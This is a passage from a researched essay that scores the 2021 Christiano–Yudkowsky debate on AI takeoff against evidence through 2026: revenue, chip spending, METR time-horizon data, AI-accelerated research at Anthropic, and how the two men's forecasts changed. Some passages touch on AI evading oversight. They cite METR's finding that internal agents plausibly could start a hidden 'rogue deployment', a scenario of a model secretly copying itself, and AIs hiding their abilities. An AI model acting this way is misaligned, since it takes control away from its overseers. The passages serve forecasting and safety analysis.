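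Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned 2026 spending to rising memory chip prices, and that these prices also raised Meta's forecast. Part of the growth in the table therefore comes from higher prices rather than more equipment.

Prices have risen as Christiano predicted, but the evidence is more mixed on his prediction that chip manufacturing would also grow massively. The most advanced chips depend on extremely complex printing machines, and Wiblin says the number in operation is growing by only about 20% a year. Factories are therefore expanding much more slowly than demand, and the rest of the growth in computing power has to come from better chip designs and from giving AI a larger share of the factories' output.

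### Has anyone spent $50 billion on one model?

Yudkowsky's $50 billion threshold can be read two ways, because he worded it differently on consecutive days. On 21 September he talked about spending on "particular AGI megaprojects", and on 22 September about the amount invested in a model.

On the first reading, the world has probably passed the $50 billion threshold. In January 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate, a project with the investment company SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build $500 billion of data centers in four years. That is ten times the threshold, but it is planned spending, and the data centers will train and run many models.

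On the second reading, the threshold is probably still several years away. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train in 2022, and Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was rising about 2.4-fold a year. From $100 million, that trend reaches about $3 billion in 2026 and $50 billion around the end of 2029. Companies now spend much more on experiments and on running models for customers than on any final training run, so the cost of a single model is a poor guide to the size of the boom.

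Christiano had anticipated this problem, warning in the same conversation that the idea of a "single model" would get messy and that several firms would share the total. He deserves a little credit for this, but not much, because Yudkowsky had said only that $50 billion should make people start to wonder.

### Coding assistants

Christiano's most specific revenue forecast was that Codex would start out earning less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue every year.

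The first popular product built on Codex was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. It went on general sale in June 2022 for $10 a month, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told investors that it gained more than 400,000 subscribers in its first month. At full price, that is about $48 million a year. Even with generous allowances for free trials and discounts, Copilot started above Christiano's ceiling. By January 2024 it had 1.3 million paying subscribers. The number had grown about 2.2-fold a year over that first year and a half, very close to Christiano's growth rate.

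That prediction then stopped being accurate. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code to the public, a tool that carries out whole programming tasks on its own. Its annualized revenue reached $1 billion by that November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026. If coding assistants had started at $10 million in mid-2022 and doubled every year, the whole industry would have been earning about $120 million a year by then, about a twentieth of Claude Code's revenue alone.

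Wiblin gives the best explanation so far for the speed of the change. He thinks more data and computing power made the models a little more reliable at each step, until programmers could delegate a well-specified task faster than they could do it themselves. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that fails at 1% of steps finishes the task 37% of the time, while one that fails at 0.3% finishes it 74% of the time. A moderate gain in reliability can therefore turn an assistant that people constantly have to correct into one they pay for.

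One of Yudkowsky's main points in 2021 was that smooth improvement in a technology does not usually produce smooth improvement in its impact. He also picked the right industry. He told Christiano that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose something in a relatively unregulated industry, "like Codex or anime waifus" (animated AI companions). He would have won the bet he half-offered against Christiano's Codex forecast.

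### Was the revenue growth smooth?

Christiano and Yudkowsky never settled what would count as a jump in revenue. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano should win if revenue from Codex followed a smooth exponential, and that Yudkowsky should win if it looked "jumpier", and then asked how they would measure that. No company publishes a full revenue record for coding assistants, but Anthropic, which earns much of its money from programmers, has released enough figures for a rough test. The usual measure is the run rate, which is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

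| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Time to double since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion | |
| August 2025 | over $5 billion | about 3 months |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | about 4 months |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | about 2 months |

The figure for May comes from Wiblin and the others from Anthropic's announcements. Anthropic also said in February that its run rate had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Tenfold growth every year is smooth in the sense Christiano meant, since each year's revenue is the same multiple of the last. But it is also more than three doublings a year, and he had expected revenue to double once a year.

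Revenue grew faster still in the spring of 2026. Wiblin calculates that over about five and a half months, Anthropic's revenue grew at a pace that would multiply it by 85 in a year. If that continued, its revenue would equal the output of the world economy by early 2028, which can't happen. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was growing about eightfold a year, so a good part of the extra speed came from Anthropic's success.

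Christiano was right that AI would generate a lot of revenue before it transformed the world, and that this revenue would build up from earlier, worse products. He was badly wrong about how fast this would happen. Yudkowsky had allowed for a massive leap in two years, but he had also allowed for five years of stagnation, so the result did little to support his view.

Competition has held down AI companies' income less than Yudkowsky worried it might. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models, the share of revenue left after paying for computing power, rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. Competition among a few companies short of chips has not pushed prices so low that revenue fails to reflect AI's value.

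### Nvidia kept its lead

Christiano's clearest mistake was about Nvidia. In 2021, he thought it sold its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make. He expected rivals to erode this markup, noting that Google had caught up very quickly with its own chips. He said Nvidia's shares might do well in a general AI boom but would fall behind those of other companies exposed to AI, and he was happy to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, as the comparison.

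He was narrowly right over the next year. By September 2022, Nvidia's shares had lost about 40% of their value and TSMC's about a third. After two years he was wrong by a wide margin. Nvidia's shares were worth about twice as much as on the night of the chat, and TSMC's about a quarter less. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares traded at more than eight times their 2021 price and TSMC's at about two and a half times.

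Nvidia's markup grew, although Christiano had forecast that it would shrink. The company's gross margin rose from about 65% in the financial year that included the debate to about 75% three years later, which means it went from selling its products for about 2.9 times what they cost to make to selling them for about 4 times. These figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including its cheaper chips for video games, so they are lower than the markup Christiano had in mind.

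This result is evidence about Christiano's theory of crowded fields, not just about one company's shares. AI chips became one of the world's most valuable markets, and the leader's margins rose even as Google, Amazon, AMD and many start-ups competed for the market. The rivals made progress, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's chips. But a company with the best product, the software that most developers write for, and priority access to scarce factory capacity can keep its lead in a crowded field for years.

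Yudkowsky had noticed the problem at the time. He asked how Nvidia could keep up a tenfold markup, and called it "a pretty un-Paul-ish state of affairs". He also pointed out that TSMC had an advantage its rivals couldn't match even by investing billions. Christiano invited him to predict the opposite about Nvidia, and warned that otherwise Yudkowsky couldn't later claim to have been proved right. Yudkowsky answered that he had no counter-prediction, so he gains no credit here, although Christiano loses some relative to the market.

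Christiano's larger bet succeeded despite the mistake. He had said he was investing a lot of his money in AI companies in general because he expected them to keep rising in value for years before anything dramatic happened.

### Translation and self-driving cars

On 4 November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was that live translation would be about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker who listens and then types as fast as they can. He thought voice translation would probably work too, with more delay and at a higher cost, but that ordinary video-call software wouldn't include it.

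Christiano was mostly right. By 2024 a general-purpose language model could translate a text conversation between major languages well enough for Yudkowsky's artist, though it still had trouble with less common languages. OpenAI demonstrated live voice translation that May, but it was not yet a standard feature of the main video-call programs. Christiano also correctly expected the best translators to come from training one big language model and then adjusting it, with separate models for particular languages gradually disappearing.

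His guesses about the business were worse than his guesses about the technology. He imagined that Google would have a reasonably large lead and that a translation of this quality would cost about a cent a word. In fact, several companies had models that translated well, and OpenAI's GPT-4o cost about $0.00003 a word at its launch prices, less than 1/300 of his guess.

Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of achieving full self-driving in 2024. It did not, because the product it sold that year as Full Self-Driving still required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. He gave Waymo a 10% chance of covering about half of the big cities in the United States if Tesla failed. At the end of 2024, Waymo offered driverless rides to the public in only a few cities, chiefly Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. Christiano had therefore given the actual outcome, in which neither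 company succeeded, a probability of 2/3 × 0.9, or 60%. That is a decent forecast, but Yudkowsky gave no numbers to compare it with.

### World output has not moved

The International Monetary Fund estimated that the world economy grew by a little over 3% in 2025 and expected about the same in 2026. Growth since the debate began was fastest in 2021, when output rose by more than 6% as countries recovered from the pandemic. Yudkowsky had asked to exclude such recoveries when he and Christiano discussed a bet on 10% growth.

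At 3.3% a year, output takes about 21 years to double, so neither the four-year nor the eight-year doubling that Christiano expected is under way.

The AI boom does add something to growth. The four companies' capital spending is rising by about $320 billion between 2025 and 2026, which is just over a quarter of one percent of world output. Some of that increase is higher prices, and some of the money would otherwise have been invested elsewhere, so the true contribution is smaller. Yudkowsky had predicted this fairly accurately. When Christiano described hundreds of billions of dollars of spending at Google, Yudkowsky said that it might well add hundreds of billions to world output, but that bureaucratic obstacles would prevent much further growth. He also thought that having ten times as many programmers would not raise world output much, though he admitted he could easily be wrong. AI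 now writes a great deal of the world's software, and so far he looks right.

But slow growth is weak evidence for his explanation. He blamed regulators, and there are at least three other reasons why AI might not have shown up in the figures yet:

- AI agents became reliable enough to take over long programming tasks only in late 2025, and companies need time to reorganize their work around a new tool.
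- Chips are in short supply, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data-center capacity, according to Fitzgerald.
- AI still does much worse at messy work than at tasks with clear instructions. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and a real shop, with staff, suppliers and government paperwork, and often struggle.

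None of these involves a government forbidding anything. Regulation may well become the main obstacle once AI can design houses and medicines that people want but governments won't allow, but the evidence from 2026 mostly shows shortages and inexperience. AI has earned the most in software, which is lightly regulated. That fits Yudkowsky's account, but it also fits Christiano's, since he and Cotra had said the first large gains would come from industries like this.

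Christiano did not expect early automation to raise growth much either. On 21 September 2021, he predicted that robots might halve the human work in manufacturing with "very modest increases in GDP". He thought rapid growth would come fairly close to the arrival of world-changing AI, so he would expect normal growth in 2026 unless such AI is only a few years away.

Christiano had also named some results that would count against him. One was slow growth in AI as a whole. He forecast that it would rise to absurd levels quite fast, while Yudkowsky's view allowed it to stay small. Another was AI that looked very smart but added little value. The first has not happened. The second is harder to judge, because customers are paying tens of billions of dollars for AI while the world economy grows no faster than before.

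If world output grows by 3.3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to double over the four years from 2026 to 2029. Without that jump, the earliest possible four-year doubling runs from 2027 to 2030, which would require average growth of nearly 19% a year. A one-year doubling or an AI takeover before 2031 would then almost certainly count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even if AI companies had earned a lot of money beforehand.

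## Has AI sped up AI research gradually?

So far, AI has sped up AI research gradually. In early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers slower at their own work. By October 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Useful but limited systems came in between, as Christiano expected. The estimate of a doubling is uncertain, though, and nobody knows yet whether the speedup will stay gradual.

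### The doubling Christiano described

On 14 September 2021 Christiano said that at some point an AI system would make "(humans+AI) 2x as good at further AI progress". He meant the output of the whole field, after accounting for practical bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI sped up everything except the journal editors. Christiano replied that if human gatekeepers held overall output back forever, he would have been wrong. He thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. Earlier that day he had suggested measuring how long AI takes to become "twice as impactful" once its output matches people's, and guessed that this would take about a year, not weeks.

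Yudkowsky said AI doing all AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, though he didn't want to be definite before he understood what the phrase meant. He also wouldn't be surprised by a powerful prototype that nobody had used to automate much research, whether because its predecessors weren't useful enough or because big companies hadn't adopted them. A week later he said there might or might not be an odd interval, lasting two years or three months, with "strange half-genius systems running around".

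These were loose expectations without probabilities, so neither man's can be scored in bits. Christiano's was more definite, and it would have counted more against him if AI had stayed useless for research until the end.

### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task AI can handle. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half the tasks. This length is the time people need, so an AI with a one-hour horizon may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

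The best public model had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, reached 4 hours 50 minutes, a figure a METR researcher explained in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). In November 2026, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

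METR first estimated, in 2025, that time horizons were doubling every seven months. By early 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* calculated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of the companies' computing budgets. Tenfold a year is one doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR found in November, so growth had neither slowed nor sped up further by then.

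Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026), so it had to build longer ones. That is expensive, since timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of their work. Because it needed longer tasks, METR measured the one-hour and 27-hour figures on different sets. Those two figures alone imply a doubling about every 4.2 months.

METR had treated the human completion times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also change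 if METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

An AI can have a long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers without being a good researcher. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can check code automatically but have no quick way to tell whether a research direction was a good choice. Yudkowsky's phrase about half-genius systems fairly describes an AI that can do several days of programming but can't design one useful evaluation.

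### Programmers with and without AI

The best evidence on real work should come from randomised trials. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Developers took about 20% longer on average with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

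METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but largely failed. METR (2026) explained that February that many developers had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones AI helped least, so the trial would underestimate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

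The remaining evidence comes from surveys. METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how much faster they worked with AI around March 2026, and separately how much more valuable their output was. The answers averaged around twofold. Anthropic staff gave a median of fourfold that month, and by autumn their informal estimates had reached about twelvefold. These figures are poor measurements, since the developers in 2025 were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Developers' refusal to work without AI, even when it meant giving up paid work, is better evidence that AI had become useful.

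### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026, each person contributing code merged eight times as much per day as in 2021–24. Research did not go eight times as fast, because people also have to choose experiments, interpret results and persuade one another.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used a standard economic formula to work out what the eightfold figure implies. In the formula, research output is *C*^*b* × *W*^(1 − *b*), where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work, and *b* is the share of time researchers spent on code before AI. If *C* rises eightfold, *W* stays the same and *b* is one half, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

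The formula assumes that code can partly replace other work. Kwa varied how easily it can do so and found that the gain stayed at about threefold. If code is a poor replacement, researchers use the time AI saves them for other work, so to merge eight times as much code they must be coding more than 20 times as fast, which frees a lot of time. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and coding about four times as fast is enough. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, the amount of code could only have doubled, so the data rule out that case.

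Kwa gives several reasons to expect a smaller gain. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In the 2025 trial, developers' finished tasks contained roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very uncertain. Correcting for that alone would reduce the gain to about twofold. People also ask AI for code they would never have bothered to write, such as a diagram of a project's task list, and some may simply enjoy doing so. But he had also assumed that AI helps only with code, which is a reason to expect a larger gain. His central estimate was that AI coding tools had made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as fast.

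Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, which need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. Applying both formulas to Anthropic's code figures gives this:

| Period | Code merged per person, against 2021–24 | Implied speed of researchers | Implied pace of research with the same chips |
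|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× |

These figures are probably too high for the reasons Kwa gives, but they still suggest a gradual speedup. By these figures, research sped up by a third, then by more than half, and its speed had still not doubled by mid-2026. Yudkowsky had thought big companies might not adopt the earlier versions for research, but they did so eagerly.

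### Has the pace doubled?

Anthropic's public statements moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the unpublished version of the August document was less firm. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

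METR then made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. A team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. The team concluded that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

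Anthropic's capabilities index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

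*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If 80% of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. That is probably slightly short of Christiano's doubling, and it covers one company, whereas he was talking about the whole field.

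Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 debate and now works at METR, did not work on the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Some progress comes from training on more chips, which faster researchers don't speed up. If better methods normally supply half of all progress, they have to arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes labor and chips for experiments. If both matter equally, tripling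 the pace of discovery takes nine times the labor. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times the labor, and raises it to perhaps ten because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Her tenfold figure roughly matches the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but this is weak support because developers judged their own speed so badly in 2025. Kwa's estimate, based on code, fits her figure poorly. If researchers were 2.8 times as fast in mid-2026, Cotra's method implies that overall progress was only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before. For both estimates to be right, AI would need to have helped a great deal with work other than coding, or improved a lot between June and October. Otherwise the true speed-up is nearer the 1.4 that METR got from all companies' models.

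Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold much like Christiano's. Anthropic crosses it when its overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. In early November Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

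### Exponential, or bending upwards?

The two main measures show different results. Time horizons were doubling at about the same rate in November 2026 as at the start of the year, so their growth was still exponential. Anthropic's index shows the pace of progress nearly doubling over roughly the same period. If AI were making research twice as fast, time horizons might be expected to double faster too.

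The two may differ because METR measures time horizons on public models, whereas the Anthropic index also covers models the company had not released. Time horizons may also respond late to faster research. The index itself may be misleading. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress in 2021, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" As Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026), today's indices still lack a good Y-axis, so part of the index's bend may come from its scale.

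An exponential trend is the safest description of the public record up to December 2026. There is a reasonable case that the trend has bent upward at Anthropic, but it is too uncertain to extend to the whole field. Even a plain exponential does not favor Yudkowsky, because he expected a break in the trend and the record contains none. But he didn't expect the break to come at this stage, so its absence is only weak evidence against his view.

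### Progress behind closed doors

Progress also looks jumpier from outside the AI companies than from inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), notes that among public models alone, progress jumped once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. When unreleased models are included, that jump is part of a steady acceleration.

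Christiano anticipated this in 2021, when he said that usefulness would rise smoothly, with "step sizes determined by arbitrary decisions about when to release something". If a company improves its best model by one point a month but releases a new one only every six months, customers see jumps of six points. Jumps in the public record are therefore weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view unless they also appear in companies' internal records.

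The same secrecy weakens one of the main advantages of a gradual takeoff, which is that people get warning. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected much acceleration either. They followed the field full time and still underestimated the speedup until METR saw Anthropic's records.

Outside evaluators occasionally get to examine companies' internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the AI agents they use internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without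 human knowledge. One of Yudkowsky's 2021 scenarios begins with a model in internal use building a hidden copy of itself and ends in superintelligence. METR's conclusion is about something far smaller, but both concern systems that the public cannot see.

### Could it still explode?

People have now seen AI that is mediocre at improving AI, before any that is great at it. Nobody has yet seen AI do all the research, or the pace of research double a second time. Forecasters estimate what full automation would be like using models of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster without needing more chips.

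Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop with three stages. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases the total research effort (which also depends on experiments), and more effort produces better AI. The explosion happens only if the whole loop is strong enough to make each round faster than the last.

The arithmetic is simple if AI does all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and AI that is twice as good supplies twice as much labor. Let *a* be the weight of labor in research effort, so that doubling labor multiplies effort by 2^*a*. Let *r* be the number of times AI's ability doubles when total past effort doubles. Each new doubling of ability then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much additional effort as the last one, and AI supplies effort 2^*a* times as fast. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the one before:

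| Weight of labor (*a*) | Doublings of ability per doubling of effort (*r*) | Months for successive doublings, if the first takes 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unlimited (ideas never get harder to find) | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 12, 11.6, 11.2, 10.8 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 12, 16.4, 22.4, 30.6 |

Progress speeds up if *a* × *r* is more than 1 and slows down if it is less. Christiano's extreme case of 12, 6 and 3 months appears only in the first row, where experiments need no extra chips and ideas never get harder to find. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, progress barely accelerates even if *r* is 2.

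In practice the supply of chips is growing too. Kwa estimates that it triples each year, which by itself would multiply research effort by about 1.6 each year, so progress would continue even in the last row.

Davidson thinks METR's findings moderately raise the odds of an explosion. AI's labor has grown quickly with only a moderate rise in ability, so the first stage is stronger than he had believed. The doubled pace also refutes some economists' view that a shortage of chips would stop extra labor from helping much. But he thinks the shortage could still limit progress later, and that some better methods may only show up in larger training runs. He is still unsure whether an explosion will happen, but even without one, he expects that fully automating the research would make AI progress two to three times as fast.

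Cotra is more worried, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz cites a less extreme extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal figures. In it, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

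All of these paths are smooth, including the explosive ones. A sudden break would need something else, such as the removal of a human bottleneck. Christiano argued in his 2018 essay that removing people would not cause a break, because they would be contributing little by the time they dropped out. Evidence from 2026 partly contradicts him. AI writes code far faster than people do, but the overall pace of research has at most roughly doubled, so the work AI does badly is holding the rest back.

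Suppose AI does nine-tenths of the labor almost instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Labor is then ten times as productive, and by Greenblatt's formula research runs about 3.5 times as fast. If AI then takes over nine-tenths of the remaining human work, labor becomes 100 times as productive and research runs nearly 13 times as fast. The second step automates only a tenth as much work as the first but speeds up research by about the same factor. If AI's judgment about research improves slowly, the speedup will be steep but gradual. If that judgment arrives all at once, the result will look much more like what Yudkowsky expected.

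## How have the participants changed their views since 2021?

Christiano has moved a long way towards expecting a fast takeoff, probably in large part because he now thinks powerful AI could arrive very soon. Yudkowsky has conceded that language models went further than he expected, and that AI took longer than he expected to go from weak to strong human performance. He still expects human-level AI to turn into superintelligence quickly.

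### Christiano in 2022 and 2023

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a list of 43 reasons why building AGI would, by default, kill everyone. Christiano replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) and accepted about half of the list. He agreed that an AI takeover might look like an abrupt coup, and he thought AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority within a few years. He wrote that the step from AI having a large impact to an unrecognisable world would probably take years, but that there was "a real chance" it would take only months.

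Christiano still disagreed with Yudkowsky about what would come just before the dangerous AI. He saw no crucial point at which an AI becomes smart enough to improve itself, because AI would do research much as people do and gradually get better at it. Before any AI could build nanotechnology and overpower humanity, he expected weaker AIs to have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research. Yudkowsky often imagined AIs that hide their abilities while they wait, but Christiano thought training would weed these out because developers constantly reward AIs for impressive work.

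He also expected AI to greatly speed up alignment research by the time it could double the pace of AI research overall. Anthropic may now be close to that doubling, and alignment researchers disagree about whether AI has sped up their field as he expected. Some say that companies train models on work that is profitable and easy to check, so the models write software far better than they do the conceptual research alignment needs. Others point to published experiments in which AI agents did useful safety research by themselves.

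In April 2023 Christiano discussed takeoff on the podcast *Bankless*. TechRadar quoted him as saying that Yudkowsky expected an "extremely fast transformation once you develop AI" and that Christiano's own view was a little less extreme. He described AI progress as moving up through the gears. Fortune (2023) led with his remark that there might be a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level.

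That figure covers much more than AI seizing power. In a breakdown from the same month, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces, he put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Of this, 22 points came from AI takeover, 9 from most people dying for other reasons, such as more destructive wars, and 15 from mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia. None of these numbers is a probability of a fast takeoff.

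### Did Christiano make the updates he promised?

Christiano had said that an AI gold medal would raise his odds of transformative AI by 2040 to perhaps 40% and of a hard takeoff to perhaps 50%, or somewhat less if the AI failed on the hardest problems, which it did. He is not known to have announced new odds because of the medal, so outsiders can't tell how much it changed his views.

In spring 2026 a LessWrong commenter reported that Christiano had said a few days earlier that he now gave a slow takeoff, by his own growth criterion, only a 40% chance. This is second-hand, and the other 60% may include futures in which world output never doubles in a year. If nearly all of it is fast takeoff, his odds on a fast takeoff have risen 3.5-fold since 2021, more than the 2.3-fold rise that the full update he promised would have produced.

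| When | What he was forecasting | His figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Fast takeoff by his growth criterion | about 30% |
| February 2022 | Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Spring 2026 (second-hand) | Slow takeoff by his growth criterion | 40% |
| September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same within three years | 15% |
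| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year, if developers don't slow down | about 1 in 3 |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | about 10% |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within three years, if companies don't take proactive steps | near 50% |

The September figures come from Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), where he warned that they only expressed his subjective beliefs. The one-year figures for November come from his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (2026), in which he says the risk over the next year looks more like 10% than 1%. The three-year figure comes from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026).

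Christiano's estimate of the one-year risk more than doubled in ten weeks. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled, and Mowshowitz (2026) presents Christiano's new predictions as a reaction to it in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Rounding may explain some of the change, since "more like 10% than 1%" is imprecise.

Christiano's timelines are now much shorter. He puts a one-in-three chance on superintelligence within a single year, assuming that developers continue at the current pace, which he is trying to persuade them not to do. That is nearly the probability he had promised, after a gold medal, to put on transformative AI before 2040, and superintelligence is harder to reach than transformative AI.

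Much of the change in Christiano's view of takeoff follows from this. World output is still growing at its usual rate, so if superintelligence arrives in 2027 and then quickly doubles output or takes over, the takeoff is fast by his criterion, even if AI improved smoothly until then. His higher odds of a fast takeoff therefore don't mean that he has accepted Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one.

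His view of the final stage has also changed. In September he wrote that within six months of full automation, AI research could make more progress in methods than it has since the transformer was invented in 2017. That would be about 18 times the average pace since then. The most extreme takeoff he found plausible in 2021 had only one doubling in the first six months after AI took over, while the new scenario would have nine if each of the nine years of progress counts as one doubling. He presents this as a possibility and calls the evidence for it very uncertain.

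The mechanism is still the one he described in 2021, and nothing in his September statement depends on a small project discovering a secret. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him on the companies' work on better algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now." He told Patel that the companies can't keep their models and methods safe from thieves, so slowing down in the middle of an explosion would have serious downsides. He also doubted that anyone assesses risk well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

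### What Yudkowsky has conceded

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that nobody would reach AGI by stacking more layers. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the model was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would scale to, and that he worried about the next one. Revising his view of language models made him more alarmed, and that same week he called in *Time* magazine for governments to shut down all large AI training runs.

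Yudkowsky later made a concession that bears more directly on takeoff. In a forum exchange from about 2025, he confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He had long argued that the gap between the two is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a village idiot, so an AI that reached the village idiot's level would soon pass Einstein's. Christiano was closer on this point, since he had expected AI to move slowly through the human range on many tasks. AI did cross that range quickly in mathematics, as Yudkowsky expected, but his concession was about how intelligent AI seems overall.

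Yudkowsky added that his concession did not extend to the vast range of intelligence above Einstein's. Nothing that has happened so far tests his view of what happens after AI passes the best humans.

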